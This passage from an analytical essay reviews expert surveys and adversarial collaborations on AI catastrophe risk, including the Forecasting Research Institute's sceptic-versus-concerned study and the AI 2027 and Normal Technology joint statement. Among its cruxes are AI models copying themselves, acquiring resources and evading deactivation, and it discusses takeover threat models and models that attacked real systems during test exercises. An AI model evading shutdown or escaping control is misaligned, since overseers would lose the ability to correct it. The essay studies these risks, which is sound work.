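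It is less clear what these respondents had in mind. The team defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its example answer is about a tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so someone worried about "bad actors" could be thinking of spam or of a pandemic.

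*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences, some of them on policy, business or ethics. In late 2024, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 65% about AI being used to impersonate people. Only 25% were as concerned about job losses, so experts do not agree about every familiar harm. Pew's list of concerns left out misalignment, so the survey can show wide agreement on misuse but not whether agreement on misalignment is narrower.

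Luye Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, at 40.9%, was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive and 9.5% sceptical. The data appear to come from Bao's doctoral research in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and so to predate ChatGPT. Bao found that scientists and the public saw similar levels of risk, but scientists saw more benefit.

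The Delphi study doesn't show that its experts rank misalignment above misuse. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), they gave the highest probability of catastrophe, 21.5% within five years, to AI with "dangerous capabilities". That category includes misalignment, but also weapons development and cyber offences, so an expert who worried only about terrorists could have given it a high rating.

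### Whether researchers dismiss existential risk

O'Donovan and colleagues call their 3% figure a corrective to the focus on "long-term, speculative risks" in AI safety. They infer that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, not a potential superintelligence. Some respondents clearly do, including one who wasn't worried about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" but was worried about what people do with much stupider systems.

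The UCL survey's 3% figure counts only researchers whose top worry is extinction, so it doesn't show how likely the other 97% think extinction is. They might put the chance at 5% but consider some nearer harm almost certain, or they might put it at zero. Researchers with the first view would want far more spent on preventing extinction.

Another result from the UCL survey fits poorly with the paper's interpretation: 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some of the 51% may have meant something fairly modest. But a researcher who expects machines to match people at most cognitive work may not think of AI as normal.

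UCL found that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, but they could think this without dismissing extinction. The 87% includes people who see the benefits and risks as equal. A researcher could also give extinction a 5% chance, expect enormous benefits otherwise, and say that the benefits are greater, as many of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey apparently would.

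Few AI experts seem to dismiss the risk of major harm outright. When Pew asked them how likely AI was to cause major harm to humans within 20 years, 20% said extremely or very likely, 30% somewhat likely, 38% not too likely and only 8% not at all likely. "Major harm" could mean much less than extinction, so these answers are weak evidence of what experts think about extinction.

More direct evidence comes from the American public. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why people rejected the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of those who disagreed, 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, while a larger share said other problems were more pressing. Researchers may reason differently, but the study shows that people can decline to prioritise a risk without thinking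 it unreal.

The UCL team replies that a survey asking for a probability of extinction imposes its own frame. This is a good objection, given how much the format of such questions can change people's answers. But asking for "one thing" also imposes a frame, because it hides every worry except the first. Asking the same researchers both questions would show how many of those who name misuse also take extinction seriously.

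Karanam reads the results more cautiously than the survey paper does. She notes that about the same share of researchers named existential risk in universities as in industry, and that more researchers worried about alignment or control than named existential risk. She concludes that the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into mainstream thinking, though existential risk remains a small part of researchers' worries.

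### Smaller disasters

AI experts and superforecasters disagree sharply about extinction but nearly agree about smaller disasters. In the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction about an eighth of the probability that AI experts did.

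The low threshold probably explains much of the agreement. One train crash or hospital failure could kill 50 people, and a forecaster who expects AI to run more trains and hospitals can expect such an event without a theory of superintelligence. The forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Several of these are accidents that involve no malicious user and no AI pursuing its own aims.

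Both groups also agreed that if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Combining the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, although both panels seem to be saying that AI could soon do serious damage. If each of the 18 risks that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts above 10% had exactly a 10% chance, and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

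1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The risks surely overlap, so the implied combined probability is lower, but it can't be below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. LEAP's experts gave about 16% for a slightly longer period, even though their question set the threshold at 50 deaths and the Delphi study set it at a million. Part of the difference may be that the Delphi study, as MIT explains, also counted "civilization-scale intangible harms", such as a collapse of democratic norms or privacy. An expert who thinks AI is already destroying privacy could give a high figure without expecting any deaths.

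The public was less pessimistic than the experts on the LEAP question, at 35%. Pew found the opposite, with 35% of the public and 20% of experts calling major harm extremely or very likely. The questions differ in period and severity, and people attach different probabilities to phrases like "very likely", so neither survey shows that experts are generally calmer or more alarmed than the public.

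### Why misuse is easier to accept

The simplest explanation for the wider agreement is that researchers have seen misuse happen. By 2023 deepfakes were easy to find online, and it was already clear that fraudsters were interested in them. Misalignment was then known mostly from theory and laboratory experiments. That changed in the summer of 2026, when AI models attacked real organisations' systems to complete test exercises. The AI Impacts, UCL and Pew surveys all took place earlier, so a survey today might find more concern about misalignment.

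Expecting misuse also requires fewer assumptions. To expect more fraud, a researcher only needs to believe that fraudsters will use a better tool when they get one, whereas expecting a misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe requires accepting a chain of premises like Carlsmith's. If 80% of researchers accepted each of three such premises, and accepting one made a researcher no more likely to accept the others, only 51% would accept all three. In practice the same people tend to accept several of them, so the share would be higher than 51% but still below 80%.

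This reasoning also applies to severe misuse. A terrorist who wants to cause a pandemic with AI's help still needs materials, laboratory skill and a pathogen that spreads. The 73% who were concerned about dangerous groups may overlook these obstacles because a terrorist's motive is easy to understand, whereas an AI with harmful goals is much less familiar.

A third reason is timing. AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, and its respondents' combined forecast put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away. Many of them would therefore have expected the most dangerous systems to arrive near the end of that period or after it. The UCL results also support this explanation. Of researchers who think AGI is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who do not.

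Some researchers may also prefer to focus on misuse because it puts less blame on the people who build AI. Karanam notes that this focus matches what technology optimists want from regulation, which is to restrict how people use AI and leave its development alone. But two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects, so most of them do not seem to be trying to avoid blame.

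### How much AI adds

Researchers agree less about misuse when the question is how much harm AI adds. If a gang would steal $1 million a year without AI and steals $1.2 million with it, AI may have played a part in every theft, but it has added only $200,000. A researcher could be extremely concerned about fraud and still think AI makes little difference to it.

Disinformation is a clear example. The Delphi experts put false information among the five most severe AI harms of the next five years. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were less alarmed in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), which studied cases from that year's elections worldwide. Half involved no intent to deceive. For the rest, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. They argued that political misinformation depends mainly on people's willingness to believe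 it, which AI does not create.

AI has, however, made at least one group of propagandists more productive. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russia-linked news site that began using a language model to rewrite articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive as before.

Both findings could be right, because output and influence are different things. A campaign's influence depends roughly on

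number of articles × readers per article × chance of changing a reader's mind

If a site doubles its output but its audience has no more time to read, each article gets half as many readers and the total influence stays the same. AI would add much more influence if it made the content more persuasive, for instance through chatbots that argue with one person at a time. The evidence from 2024 is little help in judging that, since it mostly concerns images, recordings and articles, and models have improved a great deal since.

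Cybercrime at least has a running total. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. In the same LEAP wave, the median expert forecast these annual losses under slow and rapid AI progress:

| AI progress up to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

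Rapid progress therefore adds about $24 billion a year by 2031, or 52%. This counts only the added effect of more capable AI, because criminals would use AI in the slow scenario too. Many forecasters expected deception to cause much of the increase, through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages, which are mostly improvements to old kinds of fraud.

The median expert expected reported losses to grow more slowly than they have recently. Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median forecast was growth of 14% a year with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress, though the experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario. Nobody knows how much of the growth since 2022 was due to AI, so it is hard to say what losses would be without AI. Changes in how many victims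 report crimes could also affect the total.

Experts disagree about skilled hacking too. Some LEAP forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model in 2026 as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in its ability to find them was unclear.

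How much such a jump helps an attacker depends on what was limiting the attacker. If a skilled group spends half its time writing code to exploit flaws, and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole attack takes 55% as long as before. An amateur who could never have written the code gains much more, because AI makes the attack possible. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Even so, LEAP forecasters who expected high losses thought attackers would benefit more, because many organisations run old software and people are still easy to fool.

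## What happened when optimists and pessimists worked together to find common ground?

People on opposite sides of the dispute over AI catastrophe have tried several times to work out together where they differ. They agreed on a good deal, particularly about the next few years, and most could explain the other side's arguments fairly well. Few of them changed their views on the overall risk by much.

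### Adversarial collaboration

In 2001, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed adversarial collaboration as a replacement for the usual exchange of published critiques, in which scientists tend to attack the other side's weakest argument. In an adversarial collaboration, two opponents design a study together and agree in advance which results would count against each of them. Sometimes a neutral third person keeps records and settles disputes.

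In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman traced the idea to a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When that result came in, she would take only minutes to find a plausible reason why it didn't. He did the same when she designed a test of his view. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". People find it hard to reason from their theory to a result they don't expect, but once they know the result, they only have to find a small change to the theory that makes it fit.

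He therefore expected the method to change few minds. He thought it was useful because each side pushes for experiments that might embarrass the other. This exposes weaknesses that a theory's supporters would not have looked for, and outsiders can see which theory its supporters keep having to revise.

Later experience is slightly more encouraging. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said they had updated their beliefs, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers wrote to 87 people and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

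The method is poorly suited to AI catastrophe because nobody can run an experiment that would settle the dispute. Opponents can only look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute, and hope to learn some of the answers early.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute brought the two sides together in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had left AI experts and superforecasters far apart. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to give figures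 above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety work and funded this study, suggested the first candidates for the concerned group.

Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years.

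For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
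|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate went from 250 times the sceptics' median to about 170 times, but the discussions may not have caused much of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

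The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median estimate was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

### How much a crux is worth

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They forecast 33 of them in about ten minutes each and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the overall risk if it happened. All but one of the questions had a deadline around 2030.

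Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its "value of information" (VOI), which is how much a person can expect to learn from the answer. Let p be the person's current probability of catastrophe and c the probability that the crux event happens. Let p₁ be their probability of catastrophe if it does happen, and p₀ if it does not. Then

VOI = c × D(p₁) + (1 − c) × D(p₀)

where D measures how far a new probability q is from the old one:

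D(q) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithms are base 10. They give changes near zero more weight than squaring the difference would, which matters when half the participants start near 0.1%.

In the report's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. That would raise her estimate to 28%, and otherwise it would fall to 15.7%. D is about 0.0080 for the first change and 0.0027 for the second, so

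VOI = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice. The crux is worth about 2% of that, which was enough to rank it among the concerned group's best.

An event can be alarming and still have a low VOI if the forecaster thinks it very unlikely. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, but they gave this only a 0.25% chance. Even a likely event has a VOI of zero if it wouldn't change the forecast. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster called Eve thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people, but she would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% with or without the attack.

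Six questions had no value to the median member of either group, including whether the American government would require testing before companies deploy AI and whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year. Each group's most valuable question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. These people were the tournament's superforecasters for the sceptics and five well-known alignment researchers for the concerned group. Participants would probably have assumed that new evidence had convinced these people, rather than simply copying them.

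The two groups also forecast whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%, and both said it would barely affect their view of the risk. AI has since solved dozens of open problems and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, the mathematical results of 2026 should have left their disagreement roughly unchanged.

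### The crux that was expected to help most

The question most likely to bring the two sides together was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. To estimate its effect, Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, the "value of discrimination", which is how much a question can be expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. They calculated it for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median pair had the aliases Blake and Yael:

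| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly moves. If they don't, it shrinks to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts to get a 22% chance of the first result, and expected the gap to shrink by 5.35%, or about 1.2 points. They measured disagreement with logarithms, but a plain average of the two gaps also gives a reduction of about one point.

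Even this small reduction in the expected gap occurs only because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does. Yael's two possible future estimates, weighted by Yael's own probabilities, average 22.9%, the same as Yael's current estimate, since nobody can consistently expect to become less worried. So the question would help mainly by reassuring the concerned group if the event doesn't happen.

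The answers to other questions would probably push people further apart. Riley, who put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, would drop to 15% if at least three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, and would otherwise rise to nearly 34%. Claire, a sceptic who put it at one in a billion, would not change her estimate either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to lower their estimates that much, so the expected disagreement between Riley and Claire grows to about 33 percentage points.

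### Why the gap persisted

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had not understood each other, as critics of the 2022 tournament had suspected. At the end of the project, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was technically difficult.

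The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out one notable argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A reader pointed this out when the Forecasting Research Institute posted its results. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can recite an argument without understanding why others find it compelling.

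Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of the dispute. The median concerned participant put the chance of METR's finding at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%. But even if they learned whether METR had made the finding, most of their disagreement would remain, partly because of arithmetic. A sceptic at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of reaching 1% later, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The organisers tested each crux separately, so nobody forecast the effect of several surprises together, which might be much larger.

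Longer-term expectations matter more. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected AI to struggle with physical work and a long tail of difficult tasks, and they gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely.

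The groups came closest to agreeing when the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and used a broader set of harms, which included extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When AI causes one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

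(The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.) Both groups agree that AI could eventually do great harm, and several sceptics said even their own low figures for extinction worried them. This agreement is less useful for deciding what to do now, because someone who expects the danger after 2200 can reasonably leave most of the work to later generations, and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead.

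The last explanation is that the groups reason differently about more than AI. Sceptics thought of extinction as the end of a long chain of events, each of which could fail to happen. If there are five steps and each has a 50% chance, extinction has a 3% chance. Concerned participants thought of survival the same way. If five things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving. Both calculations are correct, but they don't establish which list of steps is right. Sceptics also gave more weight to the historical record, in which big changes usually take time. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to other species.

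One reader objected that the two groups might not differ in their general outlook, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue from theory when the historical record favours the other side. Another replied that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so the side whose case needs more steps should bear the burden of proof, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is strong evidence against the argument for AI catastrophe. That is a reasonable worry, but the superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about the next year or two. Testing both groups on disputes unrelated to AI would show whether they reason differently in general.

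### What 22 people can show

We can't tell from the study how common either view is, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. The study is better evidence about whether argument changes people's minds. These participants were well informed, and the organisers paid them to engage with their opponents. If their views hardly changed after eight weeks, an ordinary public debate is unlikely to do better.

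The rankings of individual cruxes are much less reliable. With 11 people in each group, many of the differences between questions could be due to chance. Answers also changed with the time spent on them. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two deadly AI incidents, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the incidents happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, so the same kind of event went from greatly raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it.

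People may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates of the risk, yet some lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers were becoming more interested. Kahneman and Treisman also had trouble predicting their own reactions.

Members of the same group sometimes disagreed. On a question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

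### The joint statement of 2025

The best-known later attempt at common ground, which used no forecasting scores, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Both works appeared in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change.

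In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, along with the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, failed to find any. Carlini then brought all five authors together and wrote the first draft of a statement, which the others revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November. It has eleven points:

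| What both teams accept | What they still dispute or qualify |
|---|---|
| 1. AI will be a normal technology until there is strong AGI | The *AI 2027* team thinks this may stop being true somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI, if it came soon, would not be normal | Whether developers can build it in a laboratory |
| 3. AI will soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks | How much the scores reveal about real work |
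| 4. AI may still fail at mundane tasks, and strong AGI may not come this decade | Whether fixing the failures takes five to ten years or much longer |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important follows quickly |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved | Whether other safeguards could be enough |
| 7. AI must not control critical systems or make important decisions | The *AI 2027* team might allow it later, with rigorous proof of safety |
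| 8. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial | |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI | |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | |
| 11. A secret, rapid jump in AI capabilities would be dangerous | Whether AI that improves itself would cause such a jump |

The qualification about alignment matters most for safety. Both teams think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not rely on alignment as the only defence. Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as helpful but expect other ways of controlling AI to provide much of the protection. The *AI 2027* team agrees about weaker systems but expects those other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make solving alignment essential. The two teams could therefore support the same research today and later disagree about whether a company may release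 a system that nobody has shown to be aligned.

The signatories also agreed less about timing than it appears. All five thought strong AGI would "probably not arrive before 2029", but the *AI 2027* team accepted this "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date was 2030. Someone with that median might give strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029, while someone who expects people to outperform AI in many jobs for 50 years might give it almost none, and both could accept the statement. Agreement also did not guarantee accuracy, since some of the teams' shared predictions about the next few years already look wrong.

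### Whether there is a middle ground

Two months before the statement appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find. They see each as a worldview whose parts support one another. For example, if adoption is slow, society has time to notice and correct mistakes, so drastic precautions seem unnecessary. But if AI can automate its own research, progress may outrun adoption and leave no time for correction.

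This seems right as a point about forecasts. Someone who is unsure whether AI will rapidly improve itself has to give each future some probability, because predicting half an intelligence explosion wouldn't be a sensible compromise. But they can still take a middle position on what to do by looking for measures that are worthwhile in either case. The last few points of the statement are an attempt at that.

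In July 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander, writing with the *AI 2027* team, had published his own critique, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggested, even in professions such as medicine, where errors can do serious harm. He also argued that control without alignment would not be enough. The two teams' statement a few months later settled neither dispute, but it shows that they could criticise each other in public and still write down what they agreed on.

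### Disagreement within the worried camp

Agreeing on the basic danger does not make people's estimates of the risk converge either. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that on the present course AI will almost certainly kill everyone, published a long list of his reasons. Paul Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

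Christiano accepted many premises that the 2023 sceptics doubted. He agreed that powerful AI could deliberately and irreversibly take control from humanity, that such systems might arrive before experts agreed they were dangerous, and that governments might respond badly even to a clear warning. He also agreed that much alignment research avoids the hardest problems.

Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky were mostly about how events would unfold. Yudkowsky emphasises that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters. Christiano thought they could still learn a great deal beforehand from failures in weaker systems. He also expected AI to take over research gradually, so AI systems would be helping with alignment before any could overpower humanity.

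In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of one, so the two men are further apart, in percentage points, than the medians of the concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 study were. They can still argue about particular mechanisms, such as how much can be learned about a strong system from a failure in a weak one. The groups often could not do this, because they disagreed about whether such arguments were good evidence at all.

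### What each format is good for

A list like Christiano's is the quickest of these methods because one person can write it, but the other side never has to agree to it. Both sides must accept a joint statement, but they negotiate its wording, and vague sentences are easier to sign. The 2023 study asked for numbers, which made it harder to be vague and revealed disagreements within each group, though some of the numbers were little more than guesses. The *AI 2027* and *Normal Technology* teams could combine the last two methods by each assigning probabilities to the eleven points in their joint statement.

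In another experiment, Liv Boeree hosted an "anti-debate" on AI regulation between Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball. After a conventional debate, each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own arguments and look for a solution that combined the two positions. This format tests in front of an audience how well each understands the other, but like the 2023 summaries, it doesn't require either to say what would change his mind.

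The signatories of the joint statement said they were working together on measurements that would show early which side's predicted future is happening. Most of the 2023 study's questions will also have answers by 2030. Those answers may not change anyone's mind, because some participants had already prepared explanations. If METR finds that models can copy themselves and evade shutdown, a sceptic with the alias James could reply that they may do so "only barely", and that the finding would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Zoe, from the concerned group, would be slightly reassured that evaluators had caught the problem. Kahneman's protocol allowed for this by having both sides accept beforehand that the first test would be inconclusive, and letting each then propose another.

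## When do experts use the same words for different claims?

Experts are most likely to mean different things by the same sentence when it contains an undefined term, such as "alignment", "catastrophe", "AGI" or "control". This is verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence without holding the same belief. The signatories of the November 2025 joint statement mostly avoided it by writing down what they meant by their terms. Shorter statements often leave readers to guess what the terms mean.

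### A test for verbal agreement

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell when people only seem to disagree. One of his examples comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Two people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. One says yes, because he passes to the north, east, south and west of it. The other says no, because he never gets behind it. They agree about where the man and the squirrel went, so they disagree only about what "go round" means.

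In Chalmers's test, two people who disagree stop using the contested word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute is about more than words. If that sentence contains another doubtful word, they can drop that one too. People who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife. An argument about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left in it without the word "planet". The test can fail when a language has no other words for an idea, as might happen with "good", but Chalmers thinks such cases are rare.

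Chalmers's test for verbal disputes can also detect merely verbal agreement, which he mentions only in passing. Two people who accept the same sentence each list what they have accepted, without using the doubtful word, and then read each other's list. They really agree only on the claims that both accept. The result depends on the people as well as the sentence, so one pair of signatories might agree completely and another hardly at all.

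### "Alignment is unsolved"

The sixth point of the joint statement in Asterisk is a good sentence to try this on. The signatories describe alignment as training AI to behave in line with "our values and expectations". Without the word, their position comes apart into several claims:

| Claim | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't yet train current models to behave reliably as people want | Accept | Accept |
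| On the present course, models will keep misbehaving, often in ways that tests miss | Accept | Accept |
| People need safeguards that work even when a model misbehaves | Accept | Accept |
| Those safeguards will fail as AI becomes far more capable than people | Accept | Do not accept |

The teams agree on the first three claims, and that agreement is enough to justify a good deal of caution with today's models. But a reader who saw only the heading "AI alignment is unsolved" could easily assume that all five signatories also accepted the last claim. That claim is about whether other defences will hold, and people who agree completely about how well developers can train a model can still disagree about it.

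The phrase "as people want" may also be ambiguous. A model that writes effective propaganda on request does what its user wants, but not what most of the public wants. Two people might therefore agree that models don't behave as people want, when one means that models ignore instructions and the other means that they follow bad ones. The five signatories probably all mean the first, since the research they recommend is mostly about understanding and supervising models, but a larger group might not.

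Britain's AI Security Institute recently made its claims without using the word. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter of 29 November 2026 from the institute's director and research director to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They wrote that there is no known method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They separately wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety and security techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. Both teams behind the joint statement could probably agree with that. The second claim is weaker than a prediction that the techniques will fail, and the wording makes clear which systems each claim is about.

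### What counts as a catastrophe

The estimates of catastrophe in earlier sections use several definitions, and one person can give a different answer to each without being inconsistent. Suppose a researcher called Maya considers four ways AI could cause a disaster before 2100, and thinks at most one of them will happen. The table shows which of them each definition includes:

| Disaster caused by AI | Maya's probability | Extinction | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Over 10% of people dead within five years |
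|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies within months | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sudden war kills most people and the survivors never rebuild | 0.5% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes permanent control, but people live comfortably | 4% | No | No | Yes | No |
| An engineered virus kills a fifth of humanity in a year, and society recovers | 5% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maya's answer | | 1% | 1.5% | 5.5% | 6.5% |

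If someone asks Maya for her p(doom) without defining it, she could also say 10.5%, the sum of all four.

The term "unrecoverable collapse" comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which counted a collapse as unrecoverable only if the economy or population stayed tiny for a million years. A world where AI rules over comfortable humans could have an enormous economy, so it wouldn't qualify. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about "AI takeover" and acknowledge that their definition may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

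The definitions in the last two columns don't fit on a single scale from strict to loose. Maya's 5.5% comes mostly from the risk of AI taking control, and her 6.5% mostly from the risk of an engineered virus. Preventing the first depends heavily on alignment, while preventing the second depends more on who can get hold of dangerous capabilities. Two groups could therefore report almost the same probability of catastrophe but want to spend money on different things.

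Most of these definitions also suit sudden disasters better than slow ones. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risk, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived.

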